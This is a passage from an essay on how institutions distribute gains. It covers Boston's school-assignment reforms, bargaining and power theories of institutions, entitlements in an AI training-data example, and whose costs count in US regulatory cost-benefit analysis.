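Until 2005, families ranked up to five schools. The city began with first choices, filling each school in order of priority. Children with a sibling at the school or a home in its "walk zone" generally came ahead of others, and a lottery broke ties. The city then considered second choices for the remaining seats, and so on down the lists.

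Under this procedure, some families did worse if they ranked schools honestly. Ranking a popular school second was useless because it would be full after the first round, and by the time the child was considered for their third choice, other children could have taken the last seats there. In its own guide, the city advised parents to consider less popular schools for a better chance of getting their "first choice". The West Zone Parent Group told its members to follow a popular first choice with a "safe" second one.

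Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, counted the families that hadn't learned this. Of 15,135 students, 2,910 (19%) listed two oversubscribed schools as their top two choices, and 782 of those (27%) ended up with no place. Of the 782, 63 would have got a place at a school on their list if they had left out the second oversubscribed one. That is only 0.4% of all students, but the figure covers a single mistake, which the researchers chose because they could detect it without knowing families' true preferences, and it leaves out children who got a place at a worse school than they could have had.

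The economists offered two replacements. Both were strategy-proof, meaning no family could do better by misreporting its preferences, but they differed in how they treated priorities.

Ana, Ben and Cleo are competing for places at three schools, each with one seat. Ana ranks the schools South, North, East. Ben and Cleo both rank them North, South, East. North gives priority to Ana, then Cleo, then Ben, while South gives it to Ben, then Ana, then Cleo.

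Under the first replacement, deferred acceptance, schools hold applicants only provisionally:

1. Ana applies to South, and Ben and Cleo apply to North. North holds Cleo and rejects Ben.
2. Ben applies to South, which takes him and drops Ana.
3. Ana applies to North, which takes her and drops Cleo.
4. Cleo applies to South, fails there, and goes to East.

Under deferred acceptance, Ana and Ben each get their second choice and would both gain by swapping. The other replacement, top trading cycles, lets them swap, but Ben then gets a seat at North that Cleo wanted and had higher priority for. Economists say that Cleo has "justified envy". No mechanism can always both prevent justified envy and leave no students who could all gain by swapping. In July 2005 the Boston School Committee chose deferred acceptance, and so gave priorities like Cleo's more weight than gains like Ana's and Ben's.

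So far this looks like Li's division of labour, with economists describing the options and a public body choosing, except that the goal of strategy-proofness came from the economists rather than the public. They brought it, along with both replacements, to their first meeting with school staff in October 2003. The staff then sensibly pressed them for evidence from Boston's own data, but in doing so they were asking for proof that the old system failed the economists' test.

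Hitzig (2019) makes a broader criticism in *The normative gap*. Boston's school assignment system descended from a federal court's desegregation order in the 1970s. Hitzig argues that mechanism design can put into practice an elaborate "ideal" theory of justice, which suits a society without Boston's past and diverges from policymakers' aims. On this account, strategy-proofness changed from a means into the goal and displaced older arguments about race and desegregation. Hitzig calls mechanism design a potential "technology of depoliticization" because it can make a policy harder for the people affected to criticise on moral grounds.

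The dates are evidence against the strongest version of this charge, because Boston stopped using racial and ethnic criteria in 1999, four years before the economists arrived. Economists are also not the only people who value strategy-proofness. England banned the Boston mechanism in 2007 without their prompting, and according to Sönmez, the education secretary's reason was that it forced many parents to play games to get their children into a school.

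A weaker version seems right to me, and "justified envy" illustrates it. Envy counts as justified only if the envious child has higher priority, and the city sets the priorities. A child whose neighbourhood has no good schools may envy one who lives beside an excellent school, but by this definition the envy is unjustified. The city is free to change its priorities, and deferred acceptance will respect the new ones, as defenders can point out, but this helps only if people are still arguing about priorities. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues subtitled their paper "Strategy-proofness as Equal Access". The reform equalised access to the form on which families rank schools, which is worth having but is much less than equal access to good schools.

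### How the order of filling seats undid a compromise

The second episode concerned those priorities. When racial criteria ended in 1999, many people in Boston wanted to return to neighbourhood schools, while others wanted to keep school choice. The School Committee compromised by giving walk-zone children priority for half the seats at each school and leaving the other half open to everyone.

Local children should therefore have filled more than half the seats at popular schools, since they could also compete for the open half, but their share stayed at around 50%. *Reserve Design* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2018) traced this to the order in which the computer filled the seats.

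Suppose a school has ten seats, five of them reserved for children who live in the walk zone. Twenty children apply, with lottery numbers from 1 (the best) to 20. Only those with odd numbers live in the walk zone.

If the reserved seats are filled first, they go to local children 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The open seats then go to the next-ranked children, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, who are all from outside. The school would have admitted the same ten children with no reserve. If the open seats are filled first, they go to children 1 to 5, three of whom are local. The reserved seats then go to local children 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15, so eight of the ten children admitted are local.

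| How the school fills its ten seats | Local children admitted | Others admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Five reserved, then five open | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 |
| Two reserved, five open, three reserved | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Five open, then five reserved | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 2, 4 |

When a school fills its reserved seats first, they go to local children with good lottery numbers, most of whom would have got in anyway. Fewer local children are then left to compete for the open seats, and they have the worst numbers in their group.

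Boston filled the reserved seats first. Dur and colleagues reran its assignments for 2009 to 2012 under other rules, using families' actual rankings and lottery numbers. The 2005 reform made this possible because it left families with no reason to misreport their preferences, so they would presumably have submitted the same lists under the other rules. Among 8,333 children applying for the kindergarten year for four-year-olds, abolishing the reserve would have changed only 3% of assignments. Giving local children priority for every seat would have changed 19%, so the extent of local priority did matter to families.

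Under the actual system, 47.2% of these children went to a school in their walk zone, compared with 46.2% who would have done so with no reserve. Filling the open seats first would have raised the figure to 54.8%, or 640 more children over the four years. The 50% reserve had about the same effect as a 5 to 10% reserve would have had if the open seats had been filled first.

Nobody seems to have intended this, and Dur and colleagues say that it surprised them too. Two of them, Pathak and Sönmez, had worked on the 2005 reform. In a footnote to their paper on that reform, they mention, as a technical detail about the old mechanism, that the city treated each school as two halves and assumed that students preferred the half with walk-zone priority. That choice cancelled the compromise, but even the experts who described it didn't see its effect.

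The finding came out during a dispute about whether children should go to school closer to home, which produced more than 70 public meetings. According to Sönmez, the economists told school officials and then an advisory committee in January 2013 that reversing the order would restore the policy of 1999. Officials proposed a middle course, like the third row of the table. Supporters of wider choice opposed any change. A new plan was about to limit families to schools fairly near their homes, and they felt they had conceded enough. Sönmez suspected that some of them also liked a rule that looked like a concession to the neighbourhood side without being one.

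The advisory committee recommended keeping the rule for now. Pathak and Sönmez then testified to the School Committee that the city had misled the public by accident and would now be doing so on purpose. In March the superintendent, Carol Johnson, proposed abolishing walk-zone priority because it "does not in fact actually help students attend schools closer to home", and the School Committee agreed.

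### Is exposing hidden choices enough?

A defender of informed neutrality can claim this as a success. Everyone in Boston had been arguing about the percentage, and the economists showed that the order mattered almost as much. Without people who study *f* closely, the city might still be defending a compromise that didn't exist. The economists gave each side accurate information to use against the other. The officials then chose a different option from the correction the economists had first suggested, which is good evidence that the officials still made the decision.

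I find this mostly persuasive as an argument for having such experts, but less so as an argument that their work is free of value judgements. The order of filling seats had been part of the system for years, and whoever programmed it helped decide who got into which school while thinking the choice was only about software. Experts can hand value judgements over to policymakers only if somebody has noticed them. Members of an AI standards committee who choose between two ways of measuring error could easily make a value judgement without noticing, too.

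The economists were not neutral either once they had noticed the problem. Li wants designers to report on properties such as transparency and leave others to weigh them, but Pathak and Sönmez told the School Committee that transparency should prevail. They were probably right, and staying silent while a city misled parents would hardly have been neutral, but their advice was still a judgement about what officials owe the public.

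Disclosure also has to reach people who can use it. Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2020), in *Reversing Reserves*, tested whether the public understands how reserves work, using 1,013 participants in the Understanding America Study. Many didn't account for the order in which reserved and open places are filled, so they didn't distinguish a reserve that guarantees a minimum number of places, which a group may reach without help, from one that adds places to those the group would have won anyway. Pathak and colleagues conclude that this confusion can lead people to support policies that serve their interests badly. If voters ask for a 50% reserve without knowing that it could mean either five local children or eight, they haven't yet given the designer a goal.

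Dur and colleagues recommend that cities publish the order along with the size of any reserve. Most parents would probably find a list of how many children each rule would admit more useful. But the designer must then decide how to group the children. The Boston results group them by whether they live in a school's walk zone, because the city was debating walk zones in 2013. Grouping the same assignments by race or family income would have raised Hitzig's question for the committee instead.

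## The case that institutions settle conflicts over who gains

In Boston, supporters of wider school choice opposed correcting the order in which schools filled their seats, an order that happened to favour them. In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Social Institutions*, the political scientist Jack Knight (1992) argues that institutions generally come out of struggles like this one. On his account, their main effect is to determine how people divide the benefits of dealing with one another. People who see this will try to get rules that favour them, so a theory of how institutions arise must either start from that struggle or explain what overrides it.

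Knight accepts that without institutions people would lose most of what they gain by acting together. But many different arrangements would usually provide that gain, so it can't explain why a society has one of them and not another. Alder and Birch both need a common signal, which explains why they have a standard but not why the standard is X. To explain that, one has to find out how Alder got its way. Knight argues that people with unequal power fight over their shares of the gain, and that the rules are a by-product of the fight.

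A rule can emerge in this way without a committee. Suppose that Alder now earns 1.5 even when the signals don't match, because it has other customers, while Birch still earns nothing. Let *q* be the chance that Birch sticks to Y. Alder expects 3(1 − *q*) + 1.5*q* from sticking to X and 2*q* + 1.5(1 − *q*) from switching to Y, so X is better for it as long as *q* is below 3/4. Alder's limit was 3/5 when a mismatch left it with nothing, and Birch's still is. Alder now does better by holding out even against a more stubborn rival, and if Birch knows this, it has more reason to give way. If this happens whenever a large firm meets a small one, small firms will learn to give way at once, and newcomers will find a rule already in place.

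In a later chapter, *Models, Interpretations, and Theories*, Knight compared this bargaining explanation with two rivals, one in which norms evolve and one in which competition selects institutions as a market selects firms. He preferred bargaining because it fits a wider range of social conditions. Competition, for example, can eliminate wasteful rules only where people can leave one set of rules for another.

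North conceded much of this. He remarked that people with bargaining power write the formal rules to suit themselves. He also warned in 1990, in a passage that Moe quotes, that the people who run a state with coercive force will use it for themselves at everyone else's expense. North had earlier modelled a predatory ruler who chooses the property rights that bring in the most tax revenue, even if others would produce more output, as Kingston and Caballero (2008) recount in *Comparing Theories of Institutional Change*. For example, if free trade would give an output of 140 and revenue of 20, while selling one merchant a monopoly would give an output of 100 and revenue of 30, the ruler would sell the monopoly.

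### What a better fallback is worth

Suppose Alder and Birch can earn 10 between them by sharing a charging network. If the talks fail, Alder gets its fallback *a* and Birch gets its fallback *b*. A standard assumption is that each receives its fallback plus half of the remaining 10 − *a* − *b*. Alder then receives *a* + (10 − *a* − *b*)/2 = 5 + (*a* − *b*)/2, and Birch receives 5 − (*a* − *b*)/2.

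| Fallbacks (Alder, Birch) | Gain to split | Alder receives | Birch receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 4, 0 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 4, 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Alder has a fallback of 4 and Birch has a fallback of 0. The same formula applies to both firms and each gains 3, so the division is neutral in application, but Alder ends up with 7 and Birch with 3. Anyone who calls this fair has to defend Alder's fallback as well as the formula, and Alder might have that fallback because of good engineering or because it bought up the only suitable rooftops.

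The formula also gives each firm a reason to try to change the fallbacks. Alder gains half a unit for every unit it adds to *a* or takes off *b*. Bowles and Chen (2025), in *Bargaining*, point out that people therefore divert resources from production to improving their own fallback or damaging their opponent's. Suppose either firm can spend 1 to raise its fallback from 0 to 4. If only Alder does so, it gets 7 − 1 = 6 instead of 5. If Birch has already done so, Alder gets 5 − 1 = 4 by also spending and 3 by not spending. Each firm is better off spending whatever the other does, so both get 4, when they would have had 5 if neither had spent. In a war of attrition, where each side waits for the other to give up, the contest can use up the whole prize.

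### Joining willingly and losing anyway

By acting alone, a powerful party can sometimes change what the other side would get without an agreement. In *Ruling the World* (2000), Lloyd Gruber calls this "go-it-alone power" and uses it to explain why a state might freely join an international institution that leaves it worse off than before.

Suppose two states, A and B, each get 3 under the status quo. A can set up a trade bloc without B, after which A gets 5 and B, having lost its customers, gets 0. If B joins, the two have 10 to divide. That is 5 more than they would get in total with B outside, and splitting this gain equally gives A 7.5 and B 2.5. B's government would honestly say it wants to be a member, because 2.5 is better than 0, even though B had 3 before the bloc existed.

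If A had been unable to act alone, the two would have bargained from fallbacks of 3 each and divided the 10 equally, so A's power halves what B receives. A has that power only if it does well enough alone. If the bloc without B left A with only 2, B could ignore the plan. B's share also depends on the total, *T*, that the two can produce together. B receives (*T* − 5)/2, which is more than its original 3 if *T* is above 11, so even a member that had no real choice can come out ahead.

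Gruber applied the idea to the North American Free Trade Agreement and to monetary unification in Europe. In Moe's summary, the United States and Canada moved first on the trade agreement, and Germany and France on the European Monetary System, which tied its members' exchange rates together. Mexico would have preferred no trade agreement, and Italy and Britain no monetary system, but all three joined once the status quo was gone. Moe warns that it is hard to calculate what each country expected to gain under the alternatives. Reviewing the book in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Rosecrance praised its insight into why states join but disagreed with its explanation of why international institutions have grown stronger and more numerous. Gruber's example is enough to show that joining an institution does not prove a state gained from it, but it takes much more evidence to show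 that many treaties work this way.

Koremenos and her colleagues assumed that states abandon an institution unless they gain from it in the long run. B would never abandon the bloc, because it would lose 2.5 by leaving, but A decided what B's situation outside the bloc would be.

### Winners who can make law

Moe thinks that even Knight leaves out the worst of what power does, because Knight's bargainers nearly always struggle over how to share a gain, "with no one losing". The table of fallbacks has the same limitation, since neither firm ever receives less than its fallback. (Moe makes a similar complaint about Krasner's work on telecommunications.)

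Moe compares the losers in politics to the victim of a robbery. The victim starts with both his money and his life, and a gunman makes him choose between them. Handing over the money is a rational choice between the two, and an economist could describe it as a voluntary exchange, even though the robber has removed the option of keeping both. Moe calls removing options in this way agenda control and finds the same structure in ordinary legislation. When a winning coalition creates an agency, everyone else can obey its rules or face punishment, but they can't choose to go on living under the old rules.

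The members of the coalition do cooperate with one another. Legislators and interest groups have to agree on what the agency will do, and its officials must accept the terms of the job. Moe argues that they cooperate because of what they can then impose on other people. This also gives Moe a different explanation of why institutions last. In the American system a bill can fail at many stages, so supporters need far fewer allies to block a repeal than they needed to create the agency, which can therefore survive after the original deal falls apart.

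Moe considers two replies. One is the political Coase theorem, according to which the losers could pay the winners to drop a wasteful plan. Suppose a coalition restricts drone licences, which brings existing operators 200 million dollars and costs ten million customers 30 dollars each, or 300 million in all. The customers could offer the operators 250 million to give up the restriction, and both groups would be better off. But somebody would have to find ten million people and collect 25 dollars from each. The coordination view explains institutions by the high cost of arranging exchanges, so its defenders can't reasonably assume that arranging this one would cost little. And even if the customers managed it, they would still have lost money, like the broadcasters who paid to keep their frequencies.

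The economist Holcombe concludes more generally that people with low transaction costs can bargain with each other over policy while everyone else is left out: "Transaction costs separate the elite from the masses." For example, a few drone companies can meet in one room, but they have too many customers for the customers to do the same.

The other reply appeals to a social contract. People who lose because of one agency may still accept the democratic system that produced it, because they expect to gain from the system as a whole. Moe answers that most people were born into their political system and never agreed to it. That is true, but they can still benefit from it. The customers who overpay for deliveries may gain more from the roads and schools that other coalitions provide. Moe's stronger objection is that the reply is about the constitution rather than the agency, so it doesn't explain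 why the agency exists or why it restricts licences.

Moe concedes that the coordination theorists are right if one counts only the people who agreed to create an agency, since all of them benefit from it. Moe regards whom to count as an analytical choice rather than a matter of objective truth. This is the problem of standing again, and it explains how Weingast and Marshall's theory of congressional committees could leave out the overcharged customers.

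### Why nobody believes the promise to pay

Better organisation might overcome transaction costs, but Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth*, develop a harder problem, which Acemoglu had raised in 2003. No higher authority can enforce a promise made by whoever controls the state. Two firms, by contrast, can rely on a contract because a court backed by the power of the state will enforce it.

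A dictator might promise to respect property as a democracy would, so that people will invest, but nobody can hold the dictator to this promise once people have invested. Citizens can't be held to their promises either. If they offer the dictator a generous pension to step down, nobody can make them tax themselves to pay it after the dictator has given up power. Both sides might therefore prefer a democracy with a pension to the dictatorship, yet they may still be unable to bring it about.

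*Power and Inefficient Institutions* (Busch and Muthoo, 2025) applies the argument to land reform. In parts of India and other poor countries, a few landlords own most of the land in a village and also provide most of its jobs and loans. Small farms tend to produce more than large ones, so dividing up the estates would increase total output. But it would also weaken the landlords in later bargaining over wages and credit.

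The equal-split formula can illustrate this with a simplified example. Suppose a village produces 10, and the landlord has a fallback of 6 in bargaining over it while the villagers have none. The landlord receives 8 and the villagers 2. Land reform would raise output to 12 but change the fallbacks to 2 for the landlord and 4 for the villagers, so the landlord would receive 5 and the villagers 7. The villagers would gain 5 and the landlord would lose 3, so a payment of 4 to the landlord would leave both better off. But the villagers have no savings to pay it in advance, and after the reform they would have no reason to pay it. The landlord foresees this and refuses the reform.

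Without compensation, the landlord would welcome the reform only if it raised output above 18. If the landlord's fallback had started at 3 instead of 6, output above 15 would have been enough. This agrees with Busch and Muthoo's results that inefficient institutions are more likely to survive when bargaining power is very unequal and less likely to survive when reform would bring large gains.

Some experimental evidence supports the role of commitment. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory test in which more opportunities to make commitments led to better outcomes for the group, even when players had unequal opportunities. Such an experiment can show that commitment matters when the rules are fixed and everyone knows them, but not how often a lack of trust, rather than greed or ignorance, prevents real reforms.

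Institutions can sometimes make a promise credible. Kingston and Caballero describe a theory of Acemoglu and Robinson's in which people without political rights can threaten a revolt only during rare crises. The rulers will promise reforms while the danger lasts, but nobody has reason to believe they will keep those promises once it has passed. Giving people the vote is more convincing because it is harder to take back.

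North and Weingast told a similar story about seventeenth-century England. Kings had trouble borrowing because lenders didn't trust them to repay, and transferring power to parliament and the courts made their promises believable. Moe accepts that this benefited the monarchy in the long run, but points out that the kings fiercely resisted it until violence and revolution settled the matter. The moneyed classes in parliament also gained, while ordinary people had no part in the deal. A coordination theorist can therefore correctly identify the problem the new arrangement solved, but explaining how England came to adopt it requires an account of the fighting.

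### Four explanations of why institutions differ

Acemoglu and colleagues raise the commitment problem to explain why poor countries keep institutions that make them poor. They group the possible answers into four views and argue for the social conflict view.

| View | Why a country has its institutions | What Acemoglu and colleagues say about it |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient institutions | People bargain their way to the rules that produce the most wealth | It can't explain why some countries' rules keep them poor |
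| Ideology | Leaders or voters sincerely disagree about what works | North Korea's leaders kept their policies long after these had clearly failed |
| Incidental institutions | They are side effects of accidents or of choices people made for other reasons | Countries can replace inherited rules, as Japan and Turkey replaced their legal systems |
| Social conflict | Groups with political power choose the rules that pay them best | It explains harmful institutions as deliberate choices |

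Knight's bargainers knowingly pursue an advantage, which distinguishes his account from the incidental view. His word "by-product" refers to the benefit to everyone else, which the bargainers need not intend.

The main evidence comes from European colonies. British colonists set up slave plantations in the Caribbean, but in Canada, Australia and the northeastern United States, where they settled in large numbers, they created institutions that protected property and encouraged investment. Differences in belief don't explain this well. Puritans founded a colony on Providence Island in the Caribbean, and it soon became a slave colony like its neighbours. In the seventeenth century the Dutch had perhaps the best economic institutions in the world at home, but they built extractive ones in South-East Asia. Colonists seem to have protected property where it would be their own.

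Acemoglu and colleagues also used death rates among early European soldiers, sailors and bishops. Where malaria and yellow fever killed many Europeans, few settled, and those in charge had little reason to create institutions that they would have to live under. Differences in these death rates account for about 26% of the variation between former colonies in how safe property was from expropriation in 1985–95. That is a strong relationship over such a long period, though most of the variation is left to other causes. It also supports the conflict view only indirectly, because it shows that institutions varied with the colonists' opportunities but doesn't show how anyone chose them.

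These findings are strongest as evidence against the claim that societies adopt whatever rules produce the most wealth. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that a treaty or technical standard tends to leave its members better off, because members can usually refuse it, while plantation workers could not refuse the rules imposed on them.

### How much does power explain?

How an institution began doesn't settle what it does now, so one has to look at who gains from it today. If Alder forced its signal on Birch twenty years ago, both firms may have replaced all their equipment since then and no longer care which signal they share. The distributive conflict has then become a pure coordination problem. Knight separates explaining an institution from justifying it, and he and James Johnson later defended democracy as a way of choosing institutions. Institutions can also become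 less useful over time. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that South Korea's huge business groups may have suited a country far behind the technological frontier and then outlived their usefulness.

Power is also hard to measure without looking at who won. Suppose Alder received 7 and Birch 3. If they split the gain equally, their fallbacks could have been 4 and 0, 5 and 1, or 6 and 2. Both fallbacks could also have been zero, if Alder is the better negotiator and takes 70% of the gain. A researcher who infers Alder's power from the 7, and then uses that power to explain the 7, is reasoning in a circle. Researchers can avoid this by measuring the fallbacks before the bargaining starts and using them to predict the result. The colonial death rates are useful here because nobody inferred them from modern property law.

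Moe proposes measuring power by how much worse off people are than they were under the status quo that somebody took away. This helps in the robbery, where everyone agrees about what the victim had before, but it helps less with an old institution, because the status quo it replaced was probably the result of an earlier use of power. If B's original 3 came from a tariff it had once forced on A, losing half a unit looks more like returning part of what B had taken.

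A more basic objection is that the amount in dispute may be small compared with what everyone gains. Under the equal-split formula, the difference between what the two firms receive always equals the difference between their fallbacks. With fallbacks of 4 and 0, they divide 10 into 7 and 3, but they would divide 100 into 52 and 48. Birch would be foolish to risk its 48 by fighting over a difference of 4. In *The New Institutionalism*, the political scientist Robert Bates says the field's deepest insight is that power, "if properly deployed, can create value". His work on Kenya describes leaders who used their power to improve property rights, with good results for the economy.

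Power still matters when the gains are large. If Alder's fallback rises along with the total, from 4 to 40, the split is 70 to 30 again. A firm that controls a technology everyone comes to need could well be in this position. In the land example, the reform failed despite the prospect of higher output, because nobody could guarantee the landlord a share of it.

### Do AI rules serve capital?

Critics of technology policy often rely on some version of the conflict view without explaining its mechanism. In *AI Policy for Whom*, a 2025 conference paper, Ericson, Carli and colleagues argue that current AI policy reflects and reinforces the power of capital. They find free-market assumptions in the EU's AI Act and in the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In their view, these policies put growth and innovation ahead of justice, treat people as rational individuals who can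 protect their own interests, and leave much of the responsibility for safety to companies.

Ericson and colleagues give some persuasive examples. European data protection law often lets a company collect personal data if the person consents, although few people can understand what they are consenting to. The usual penalty for breaking the rules is a fine, which a large firm can treat as a minor business cost. Ericson and colleagues would add penalties such as suspending a system or barring its maker from public contracts. In bargaining terms, these would make refusing to comply worse for a company, which a small fine hardly does.

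But the paper argues mainly from legal and political theory and from a reading of the rules, which isn't enough to show that companies got the rules they wanted. Ericson and colleagues mention strong corporate resistance to the AI Act. This doesn't refute the charge, since companies may resist a law and still win most of the changes they ask for, but it makes it necessary to compare what they asked for with what they got. The exemptions for police, border control and national security don't clearly support the charge either. They favour powerful institutions over migrants and other marginalised people, as the paper says, but the most obvious beneficiaries are parts of the state.

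Much of the argument is closer to the ideology view than to Knight's. If officials sincerely believe that markets and individual consent protect people, they may write rules that suit large companies without any company having to bargain for them. Better arguments might change the minds of mistaken officials, but a company that is getting what it wants already understands the situation and will change course only if its fallback gets worse.

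A proper test would start with the positions that companies, governments and civil society groups took before the AI Act passed. Researchers could estimate what each would have got with no law, predict whose demands would survive, and check the final text. If the conflict view is right, large companies would do well, especially those that could most easily keep their products out of Europe. That result would not be conclusive, since some of their demands may have been sensible.

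Such a test would also miss a problem that Ericson and colleagues raise. They argue that the AI Act judges harm mainly by its effect on individual users, which makes harm to a community hard to express in the Act's terms. If they are right, a community could lose without appearing on either side of the bargain, because the law does not recognise what it has at stake.

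## The case that institutions decide what counts as an interest

Knight and Moe begin with people who already have interests, and ask who wins. An older group of American economists thought this was too late a starting point. In their view, nobody can list the interests at stake in a dispute until there are rules about which interests other people must respect. If so, a designer can't first find out what people's interests are and then look for an institution that serves them.

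### Rights, duties and exposure

The American labour economist Commons (1931), in *Institutional Economics*, defined an institution as "collective action in control, liberation and expansion of individual action". Controlling one person always means a gain or a loss for somebody else. If a court will enforce a debt of 100 dollars, it creates a duty for the borrower to pay, and so creates a right worth 100 dollars for the lender. Where there is no duty, one person has a liberty and another is exposed to it. For example, an employee is at liberty to quit and an employer is at liberty to fire, so each is exposed to the other's decision.

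The 50-decibel drone rule contains both pairs. At 51 decibels a resident has a right to less noise and the operator has a duty to reduce it, while at 49 the operator has a liberty to make the noise and the resident is exposed to it. The two levels sound much alike and probably wake the same people, who want to sleep equally in both cases. But their wish to sleep becomes a cost to the operator only at 51 decibels.

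Commons thought that rules like this mostly grow out of disputes. People follow a custom until two of them disagree about it, and a court or arbitrator settles the dispute and sets a precedent. When the dispute is about unequal bargaining power, judges have to decide what price is fair, which Commons called "reasonable value". Suppose a railway charges farmers 10 dollars a load and a court decides that 7 is reasonable. The farmers save 3,000 dollars a year on 1,000 loads, and the railway loses income that it had regarded as its property. The railway might appeal to the Supreme Court, arguing that the government had taken this property without due process of law. Commons observed that the meaning of due process changes with custom, the judges and which class is dominant.

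Commons accused earlier economists of treating existing rights as a fixed framework within which people trade. He studied which rights transactions transferred. Transaction-cost economists later followed him in studying transactions, but focused mainly on their costs.

In 1971 the economist Warren Samuels illustrated the point with *Miller v. Schoene*, a 1928 US Supreme Court case about cedar trees and apple orchards. Cedar rust is a fungus that spends part of its life on red cedars, which it hardly harms, and part on apple trees, where it ruins the crop. A Virginia law of 1914 allowed a state official to order landowners to cut down infected cedars near orchards, and the state paid them nothing for the value of the standing trees. The Court upheld the law. Justice Stone wrote that doing nothing would also have been a choice, because the damage to the orchards would have continued.

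Samuels concluded that when two interests conflict, a government can't avoid deciding which one will harm the other. If it leaves the cedars alone, the apple growers must either lose apples or pay the cedar owners. The economist James Buchanan objected that the growers could have bought out the cedar owners if the apples were worth more, and that a voluntary sale would have been better evidence of the apples' greater value than a statute. That is a fair point about evidence, but it assumes that the growers should be the ones to pay, which is what the legislature had to decide.

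Allan Schmid, another economist in this tradition, asked "whose preferences count?" and argued that the answer depends on the kind of good as well as on the rule. Suppose 1,000 residents would each pay 5 dollars a year for quiet, and flying is worth 3,000 dollars a year to the operator. If the operator has the right to fly, each resident will be tempted to let the others pay, and the noise may continue even though quiet is worth 5,000 dollars to the residents in total. If every resident has a right to quiet, the operator needs 1,000 signatures, and one stubborn neighbour can stop all the flights. The same rules would matter much less if there were only one resident.

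### A rule with two efficient answers

Daniel Bromley used this idea to attack the practice of recommending rules for their efficiency. In *Economic Interests and Institutions* (1989), he argued that a government can't use efficiency to decide who should hold an entitlement, because what is efficient depends on who already holds it.

Suppose a developer wants to train an AI model on the work of a group of authors. The authors would accept no less than 100 to allow it, but they could pay only 40 to stop it. The use is worth 70 to the developer.

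| Who holds the entitlement | Most the other side will offer | Least the holder will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | 70 | 100 | Training stops |
| Developer | 40 | 70 | Training continues |

Both results are on the Pareto frontier, and trade can't improve either one. If the authors hold the entitlement, the developer can't afford to buy their consent. If the developer holds it, the authors can't afford to pay the developer to stop the training.

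Economists often use a weaker test, which asks whether the winners from a change could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Allowing the training would be worth 70 to the developer, but the authors would need 100 in compensation. Stopping it would be worth only 40 to the authors, while the developer would need 70. Since both changes fail, the test favors whichever arrangement is already in place and can't show which is better.

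This happens because 70 lies between 40 and 100. If the use were worth 120 to the developer, it would continue under either rule, and the authors would merely be richer if they held the entitlement, while a use worth 30 would stop under either rule. Bromley's argument is therefore strongest when people would demand much more to give something up than they could pay to get it.

Such gaps are common. In 2002 the economists John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies and found that people demanded, on average, about seven times what they would pay. The gap was largest for goods that people don't ordinarily buy, such as clean air. Inexperience may explain some of the gap, since the economist John List found that it was much smaller among seasoned traders of sports memorabilia. Even with experience, though, the authors would still have only 40 to spend.

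A court could also let the developer train without consent but make it pay a fee. At a fee of 60, the developer would go ahead and keep 10, while the authors would get 60 for something they wouldn't have sold for less than 100. At 80, the developer wouldn't train. A judge choosing a "reasonable" fee would therefore also be deciding whether the training happens.

Efficiency is still a useful standard. If the law were so vague that both sides spent 20 on lawyers before reaching one of these results, a clearer law could leave everyone better off. But an economist who says that efficiency requires training to continue has already assumed that the developer holds the entitlement. Who holds the entitlement also determines what each side gets if talks fail, so part of the bargaining power in the conflict view comes from legal rules.

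### Who counts when governments add up costs and benefits

Governments face a similar problem when they analyse regulations, because they must decide who has standing. Whittington and MacRae (1986), in *The issue of standing in cost-benefit analysis*, argued that economists had neglected this question. Their hard cases included foreigners, illegal immigrants, fetuses and criminals.

On their account, people or other beings can have standing by taking part in the decision, having their preferences counted, having their welfare counted if they can't express preferences, or having a representative they didn't choose. Under the drone rule, the neighbour at 190 metres takes part by objecting. A survey could record what the van driver wants. A nesting bird can't express preferences, but a biologist could estimate the effect on its welfare. The council might represent the family that moves in next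 year.

Suppose a rule costs 10 at home and brings benefits of 6 at home and 9 abroad. It has a net cost of 4 if only residents count, and a net benefit of 5 if foreigners count as well. Better forecasts wouldn't resolve a disagreement between two analysts over whom to count, because they already agree on every figure.

Facts do matter if other countries will respond. Suppose a second country can adopt a matching rule, which would cost it 10 and benefit it by 6 and the first country by 9. Neither government would act alone if it counted only its own residents, but if both act, each country gains 6 + 9 − 10 = 5. A purely self-interested government should want that deal. But this argument gives it no reason to consider people in a country that has nothing to offer in return.

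The United States has changed its position on this twice since 2023. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews federal regulations for the president, instructs agencies through a document called Circular A-4. In the 2003 version, OMB asked them to focus on "benefits and costs that accrue to citizens and residents of the United States" (quoted in GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023) and to report effects abroad separately.

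OMB replaced that version in November 2023. As Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025) explain in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, the new version let agencies include effects on noncitizens living abroad in their main analysis in some cases. If they did, OMB also wanted a supplementary estimate for US citizens and residents wherever analysts could reasonably separate those effects. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024. On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the old one (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025), and OMB did so on 12 February. The White House list of OMB memoranda shows no further change to the circular up to June 2026, so the 2003 version appears to still be in force.

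The rule that costs 10 would therefore have failed in 2022, might have passed in 2024 and would fail again now. Under either version, a careful reader should usually be able to find both the loss of 4 and the gain of 5. OMB changed which number agencies could treat as the main result. That change probably matters a lot to officials who read only the summary.

CPAC, a conservative campaign group, welcomed the reversal as "a return to objectivity". It objected to much else in the 2023 revision, but neither version is more objective than the other about whether to count effects on foreigners. Cordes (2026), one of eight invited peer reviewers of the 2023 draft, thought that research had advanced enough since 2003 to warrant a substantial update. That is a good reason to revise how agencies estimate effects, but research cannot settle whether a life saved in Mexico belongs in an American total.

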